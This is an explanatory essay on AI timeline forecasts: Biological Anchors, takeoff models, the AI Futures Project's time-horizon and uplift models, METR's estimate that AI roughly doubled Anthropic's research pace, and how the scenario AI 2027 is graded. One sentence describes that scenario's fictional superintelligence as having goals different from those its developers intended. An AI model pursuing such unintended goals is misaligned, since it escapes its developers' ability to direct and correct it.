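The cause of the Anthropic acceleration is disputed. METR investigated the company and estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to the company's research probably explained most of the increase, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. nostalgebraist instead suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later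 than OpenAI did. Progress should keep accelerating if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, but if a new training method caused the increase, progress should continue at the new rate or slow down once the company has exhausted the method's easy gains.

### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A scaling law with steadily growing compute predicts a gradual slowdown instead.

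A scaling law predicts the loss for a given amount of compute and a given training method. A forecast by date must also predict what companies will do. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated research all at once in the spring of 2026. If so, a forecast that assumed steady scaling over those years would have got the dates wrong even if the scaling law was correct.

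The forecast for 2027 depends on how one explains the break. If the new rate lasts, the loss will fall by another 0.156. Someone who accepts gw's account might instead use the average since late 2022, about 0.05 a year. A return to the old rate would mean a fall of 0.022. All three forecasts extend the same 13 points, but the highest is about seven times the lowest.

The size of the break is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives a ratio of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines. Mowshowitz mentions that the sample of code is small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some of the early progress and made the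 later drop look steeper. Anthropic's own loss curve, published on 4 December, also appears to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly.

Strangely, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. METR researchers offer a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional tokens to reason before answering. Models can write as much as they need when tested for either index, so better reasoning can raise their scores even when the loss barely changes. This would fit the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's loss hardly moved but its models improved enormously. It does not fully explain why a sudden improvement in loss would not affect the indices.

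Tests that forbid written reasoning offer some support for METR's idea. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to extrapolate the 50% horizon of models that must answer immediately. Their median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model nearly saturated the test, but even at the low end, the model passed the 2028 forecast in 2026. When models can't reason in writing, the jump in loss and the jump in ability seem to coincide.

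## Models that calculate an arrival date

To get a date for AGI from a trend line, a forecaster has to decide how much of the tracked quantity AGI requires. Several researchers have built models that combine such a threshold with assumptions about spending, chips, algorithms and how much AI will speed up its own development. These models make a forecaster's reasoning easy to inspect, and some of their inputs are now old enough to compare with what happened.

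### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 was the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. In it, she estimated when a developer would be able to afford enough computation to train AGI. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the method and reviews its record in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train AGI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$. Nobody knew the number for AGI, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Most started from the computing capacity of the human brain, but they differed on whether AI must learn to plan over seconds or years. Another anchor counted every calculation in the brains of all the animals in evolutionary history, almost all of them nematode worms. Cotra then took a weighted average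 of the anchors.

She then estimated how fast the affordable amount of compute would grow, given falling prices and rising budgets, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Multiplying compute by this gain in efficiency gives effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait for AGI is

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(C_{\text{needed}}/C_{\text{now}})}{\log_{10} g}.$$

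Suppose AGI needs ten million times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the gap closes in $7/0.602 \approx 11.6$ years, compared with seven years if it grows tenfold a year.

Under this formula, a threshold that is ten times too high delays the forecast by only 1.7 years if growth is fourfold a year. The strangest anchors therefore had little effect on it. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result.

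The median forecast was 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

### The input that failed

In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra had predicted spending and the price of compute fairly well, and so had roughly foreseen the boom in data centers. But she had left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of these errors, she forecast that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

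The 30% came mainly from one paper on image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because, she argued, researchers can work directly on a narrow test but can't do the same for a transformative system that nobody has trained. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, and AlexNet's task was easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

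Alexander puts the original gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, which makes it possible to see roughly how much each error cost.

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's compute, Cotra's algorithms | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Actual compute, Cotra's algorithms | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Cotra's compute, actual algorithms | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Actual compute, actual algorithms | 10.7 | 11.7 |

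Counting from 2020, the first row gives 2042 and the last gives 2032. Correcting the figure for algorithms accounts for 8.5 of the 9.9 years between them. Cotra's median was later than 2042, partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast.

Two critics had come close to identifying the problem. nostalgebraist complained that the model looked elaborate but depended on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned in passing that little work had gone into its forecast of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that Cotra had entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range, which made the final forecast too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

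Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new paradigm before the 2050s if the current one was too slow. No new paradigm has replaced deep learning, but Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI earlier than the model's estimate.

When Crox put the newer data into a later version of the model, it gave an arrival date of 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting so few numbers produces a date that matches current expectations. But those expectations are themselves forecasts, so the match doesn't confirm the model. The data show that effective compute is measurable and has grown fairly steadily, but they can't yet show how much of it AGI requires.

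### AI that speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model used Cotra's method to estimate the compute AGI would require, but added a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of the research that produces better AI.

The model divides AI research into many tasks, for both software and hardware. AI can do 20% of them at one level of effective compute and all of them at a higher level, and the gap between these levels is one of the model's main inputs. If AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest at the old speed, automating 20% of the work makes research 1.25 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Most of the speedup therefore comes as the last tasks are automated, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, limits research.

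Faster research does not bring proportionally faster progress, because the easiest improvements come first. Economists often describe this with an equation of the form

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta},$$

where $S$ is the efficiency of the software, $R$ is the amount of research effort, $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, $R$ may grow in proportion to $S$, and the growth rate is then proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress keeps accelerating if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. A small change in either exponent can turn an explosion into a fizzle.

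Adding the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander. The AI Futures Project gives 2040 for the version with Davidson's own settings. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

### The time-horizon model of April 2025

The AI Futures Project, a small research organization, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, along with a model of when its milestones might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their coauthors based the model's threshold on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. They extended the trend in these horizons, adjusted it for AI's help with research, and calculated when the horizon would reach the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. With median inputs, the model gave 2027 to 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the model contained mistakes.

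The most disputed part was a curve that grows faster than an exponential one. On an ordinary exponential trend, every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes five months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an unlimited number of doublings is then

$$5 + 5(0.9) + 5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-0.9} = 50 \text{ months},$$

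so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years.

The starting point also matters much less on an accelerating curve. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or 55 months at a constant rate and 34 months on the accelerating curve. Starting from one minute takes 17 doublings, which adds 30 months at a constant rate but only about seven on the accelerating curve. If a model gives nearly the same date for both starting points, its forecast depends very little on the data.

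titotal, the blogger who later explained the error in LEAP's scenario question, criticized this curve at length in June 2025, arguing that the authors had given little theoretical or empirical support for it. Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections but still considered faster-than-exponential growth plausible, and the group kept it as an option in its next model.

The forecast's main argument against an exponential curve is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must reach infinity, which an exponential curve never does. A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project's blog replied that the horizon doesn't need to reach infinity. A software engineer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time programming does ten years of programming. The physicist concluded that an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is therefore superhuman,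 and an exponential curve can reach ten years.

Kokotajlo answered with a simple model. At the start of a task the AI is ahead of the person because it works fast, but the person improves more per hour and eventually catches up. If the AI's lead is $L$ and the person gains on it by $G$ per hour, the person catches up after

$$t = \frac{L}{G} \text{ hours}.$$

With a lead of 10 points and a gain $G$ of 5 points an hour, people catch up in two hours. If better AI reduces $G$ by one point an hour each year, the horizon doubles to four hours after 2.5 years and to eight hours after 3.75 years. After five years it is infinite, because $G$ is zero and people no longer catch up.

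The physicist objected that real performance doesn't rise in a straight line, and that extra time eventually stops helping people and machines alike. Kokotajlo agreed but said that curved lines produce the same pattern. He also accepted that an exponential trend with a lower threshold was a reasonable choice. The argument shows that faster-than-exponential growth is possible, but not how soon it would begin, which the forecast depends on.

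### The rebuilt model

In December 2025 the group replaced the April model with one that follows AI research in three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding. In the second, it acquires what the authors call research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself. Two of the milestones are easy to confuse:

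- An **automated coder** can do all of an AI company's coding. The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** can do all the research too. The company would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI.

The AI Futures Project runs the model many times with different values for each input to produce a distribution of dates. The median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an automated coder, was 2032, about four years later than before. The project attributes most of the change to a new way of calculating how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and little of it to new evidence.

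The four-year shift came mainly from rewriting the equations, so the old model's range left out an important source of error. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for this kind of error. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

The new model had 33 inputs, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing one of them, which controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight inputs and predicts almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032. Fewer inputs make it easier to see what drives the result, but a simpler model may also leave out something important.

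The threshold was as uncertain as the curve. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, while Lifland estimated about 125 years. Their estimates differ by more than five doublings, or about two years of progress at the rates they assumed.

In April 2026, both forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. They had assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, because METR had revised its measurements and the newest models had kept up the fast growth that began in 2024. Kokotajlo also reduced his threshold from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

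With simple exponential growth from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April, Kokotajlo's old numbers give a wait of 66 months, and his new ones give 42. Only part of that difference comes from measurements, because no test showed that one year is the right threshold.

### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Their favorite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

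An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the benefit is the uplift minus 1. The authors assume that this benefit grows exponentially:

$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Here $u_0$ is the current uplift and $d$ is the doubling time of the benefit. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The benefit has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19$, or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

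The threshold matters less here than it does with time horizons. The full model implies an uplift of about 32 instead of 20, which delays the date by less than four months. The other two inputs matter more, as these variations on Kokotajlo's numbers show:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift of an automated coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
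| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

All these values have some support. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey, employees reported an average uplift of 4.

The five-month doubling time is harder to justify. Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25 for a model from September 2025 and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company began using internally about five months after that model and announced publicly seven months after it. Over seven months, the benefit (the uplift minus 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and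 then to five because researchers he respects believed that growth was slower.

The first survey's figure is a median among about 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the second survey's is a geometric mean. The doubling time is still correct if employees always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, but if they exaggerate more as the models become more impressive, part of the measured growth reflects their enthusiasm rather than a larger benefit.

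The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method extends this relationship and relies on a guess about how much such a company will earn when it first has an automated coder. But revenue also depends on prices and the number of chips a company sets aside for customers, and nobody knows what revenue corresponds to the milestone.

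Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results beforehand.

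| Update | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder, Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a forecast of January 2029. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Only some of the earlier forecasts had made this assumption, so the change may account for a small part of the movement in the dates.

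### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

METR was conducting its own investigation at the time. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They published their conclusions on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

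Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

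METR settled on a factor of about two for well-specified tasks, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and thought that other causes had played a larger role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. Readers who trust METR's judgment have reason to take the estimate more seriously than the published data alone would justify.

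The result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI timelines, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### The November revision

Five days later the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74.

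In August, even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November had been less than 4%.

This miss is stronger evidence against the model than a single miss normally is, because the forecast looked only three months ahead. The model was supposed to calculate how automation would change the pace of research over many years, but its estimate of how much automation had already changed that pace was apparently wrong. METR's estimate may also be too high. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.3 and AI caused 80% of that, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.23, which would have been much less surprising.

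The authors trusted METR's estimate more than their model, so they kept only the simulations that showed a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. Those simulations gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The authors compared this forecast with several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
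| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | During 2027 |
| Employees' self-reported uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Filtering simulations this way is sound if the model's equations are right and only its inputs were wrong. If the equations are wrong, the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to what happens next. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May produced later dates, which shows how sensitive the result is to one or two uncertain measurements. The authors considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

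All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo's previous median for this milestone was the end of 2028. Lifland's view changed even more. His new forecast implies an automated coder by the end of 2027, because a superhuman AI researcher can also do all the coding. In August he gave a 50% chance that this would take until 2030 or longer. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

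In December 2025, the authors had moved their dates several years later because they decided the April 2025 model overstated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. If METR is right, they corrected in the wrong direction. The April model may have come closer to the right dates despite its weaknesses, which is a reason to doubt that a more sophisticated model is necessarily more accurate.

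### Disagreement about the cause

Most of the argument since then has concerned how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. Doubling the overall pace requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Effective compute grows through bigger training runs and through better software. Call their contributions to the growth rate $c$ and $s$. If the total doubles while $c$ stays the same, software progress has to speed up by a factor of

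$$\frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}.$$

This is 3 if the two contributions are equal and 2.5 if $c$ is half of $s$. Software progress depends on researchers' work and the compute they have for experiments. If both matter equally and only the researchers get faster, their speedup has to be the square of the increase in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes that increase to be a factor of 2 to 3, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so she estimates that by now the speedup must be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

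Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt this reasoning, as described in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would by itself speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. AI would then account for less of the acceleration, and Cotra's tenfold figure would be too high.

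The twelvefold figure is weak support in any case, because it comes from polls that employees answered with emoji on Slack. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and doubts that the staff would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep using OpenAI's latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, this implies that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

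The OpenAI survey probably understates the total effect, because its figure of 1.3 excludes any help that researchers already got from GPT-5.2. The survey compares the latest models with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding assistant, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that began in March 2024. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too large for the different baselines alone to explain, so at least one of the surveys must be a poor measure of how much AI helps.

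Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI in public models, although its reported results on research automation are weaker than what METR describes at Anthropic. That would be strange if automated research were already the main source of progress. But DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

The step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field is even more speculative. In the AI Futures Project's model, this step mostly requires further AI research. People who expect the step to take much longer usually argue that AI will also need data and experience from fields where success is hard to measure. METR studied progress on well-specified tasks, so its results provide almost no evidence on this question.

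Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, which places him between Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project. He also argues that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration in public. But the AI Futures Project had good reason in August to discount those statements, since the companies have an interest in appearing to advance quickly.

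The new forecast will be much easier to check than Cotra's 2050 median. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the forecast will have been wrong about a milestone presented as likely.

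## Scenarios and public predictions, and how they are graded

The AI Futures Project's model of April 2025 accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. A scenario like this describes a chain of events and how each one leads to the next. Company leaders usually give their predictions in a sentence or two in an interview. Neither kind of forecast usually comes with probabilities or resolution criteria, so graders have to supply the rules afterwards, and their choice of rules can determine whether a record counts as a success or a failure.

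### Detailed stories and likely dates

A story comes true as a whole only if every event in it happens:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

If a story has ten events and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has an 11% chance. Adding detail can only lower that figure, but it often makes a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked only about a break.

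A scenario also has to be set at a particular time, and its authors may choose their mode, the single most likely date, instead of their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% spread thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, and she gives AGI only a 26% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Forecasts of AI milestones often have this lopsided shape. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

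Todd points out that *AI 2027* described the timeline its authors thought most likely (their mode), which was earlier than their median, so they expected events to run somewhat behind the story.

### Three scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and described each year up to 2026. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The blog Second Thoughts mistakenly counted this admission against *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo pointed out that it concerned the older scenario.

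Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", mainly because he expected more computing power and better algorithms each to add about half an order of magnitude to effective compute every year, a combined factor of about ten. John Crox found a similar factor, 10.7, when he checked the Biological Anchors model.

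Two years later, an independent scorecard rated three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best open models, such as DeepSeek V4, were only about three to six months behind. Aschenbrenner's defenders could answer that the very best models are still proprietary, and the verdict depends on rejecting this narrower reading of the prediction. The grader reasonably rejected it because the essay's advice to guard model weights and algorithms as national secrets relies on the broader one.

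*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. By mid-2027 the company's AI agents do most of its research and speed up its progress tenfold. By the end of that year OpenBrain has a superintelligence whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

### How to compute a pace multiplier

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how fast the world was moving through their story. Each numerical prediction received a pace multiplier, which amounts to

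$$m = \frac{\text{progress made}}{\text{progress predicted}}.$$

A multiplier of 1 means that progress matches the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. In the scenario, for example, coding agents rose from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score the graders accepted was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. Measured in percentage points, the gain was 2.5 instead of 13, so the multiplier is $2.5/13$, or 0.19.

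The two financial predictions did better, with an average score of 80%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The valuation prediction scored only 44%, so the average implies a score of about 116% for revenue.

A measured quantity can get two different grades if the prediction is unclear. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Its growth was only 0.66 times the pace of the original published curve, which contained an error.

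The authors then combined the 15 predictions into one number. Seven were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first to keep that subject from dominating. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the details, which they summarized as roughly 65%. Without the grouping, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping was sensible because most of the authors' uncertainty concerns what AI can do with a given amount of compute.

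To turn a multiplier into a date, they stretched the calendar from April 2025, when the story begins:

$$\text{new date} = 2025.25 + \frac{\text{date in the story} - 2025.25}{m}$$

In the story, AI automates all coding at the start of 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
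| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of averaging method alone changes the predicted date of coding automation by almost a year. The formula also assumes that the dramatic later part of the scenario will slow by the same factor as the ordinary early part. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of late 2027 to mid-2029.

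Progress at 65% of the story's pace was faster than Lifland had expected. When the story appeared, his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the story placed it in early 2027. His median therefore implied a pace of only 35% to 40%.

### The uplift score

The lowest score was 17%, for how much AI speeds up a company's own software research. The score was low in large part because a METR trial, published in July 2025, three months after the scenario, led the authors to revise their estimate of the starting point.

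METR recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

The AI Futures Project later said it would have given a lower uplift for early 2025 if it had known of this trial. An invented example shows how such a correction can sharply lower a score. Suppose the project had put uplift at 1.15 in April 2025 and predicted 1.45 by December. It now concludes that uplift began at 0.90, because AI slowed people down, and rose to 1.20. The gain of 0.30 is exactly what it predicted, but measured from the original starting value the gain is only 0.05, and the multiplier is $0.05/0.30$, or 17%.

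Kokotajlo told Second Thoughts that uplift had grown at about the expected rate from a lower level, and that the 17% score was therefore harsh. The score is a fair measure of how far uplift lagged behind the scenario, but a poor measure of how fast uplift grew. It also lowered the overall score considerably. If the five groups of predictions discussed in the grading counted equally toward a mean of 65%, the other four averaged 77%.

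### From 65% to between 70% and 90%

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the increase was real, since company revenue had grown quickly. By September, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion that the story gave its leading company. But the project had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and removing a multiplier of about 0.19 raises the average even if nothing else has changed.

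By August the largest error was in the prediction of public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. In the discussion under Lifland and colleagues' update, Kokotajlo thought that AI had become much more prominent and that the survey was perhaps the wrong measure. A reader replied that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, and Kokotajlo agreed that readers should by default trust the chosen measure over such impressions. He also mentioned a better argument for excluding the item from the pace, which is that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves.

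The authors also graded claims that had no numbers. They admitted that China had not merged its AI projects, which it does in the story, and that the race between American companies was closer than they had predicted. They judged the claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind to be "basically right". That standard was not demanding, because one version of the update supports the verdict with a measured gap of seven months and another with a gap of four.

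Since then, two of the story's main measures have moved in opposite directions. The story predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project interpreted METR's investigation at Anthropic as showing that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If software and computing power contribute equally to overall progress, software progress must have become $2 \times 1.7 - 1 = 2.4$ times as fast, so this measure, which had the worst score in February, may now be ahead of the story. The lowest of METR's plausible figures would give about 1.5, which is still behind the story.

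Time horizons appear to be growing more slowly than the scenario predicted. Its model predicted an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The available estimates for late 2026 range from about 8 to 27 hours, two to four doublings short. The shortfall is far larger when measured against companies' own work. Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as those in Google's.

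### Outside graders

Others have graded the same story more generously. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives SWE-bench Verified scores of 80% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and calls the prediction of 85% "remarkably close". The official grading uses 74.5% for Opus 4.1, and the difference probably comes from whether the model could make several attempts at each problem. Using 80% instead raises the August multiplier from 0.19 to 0.62. A delay of a month is also large for a forecast that looked only about four months ahead.

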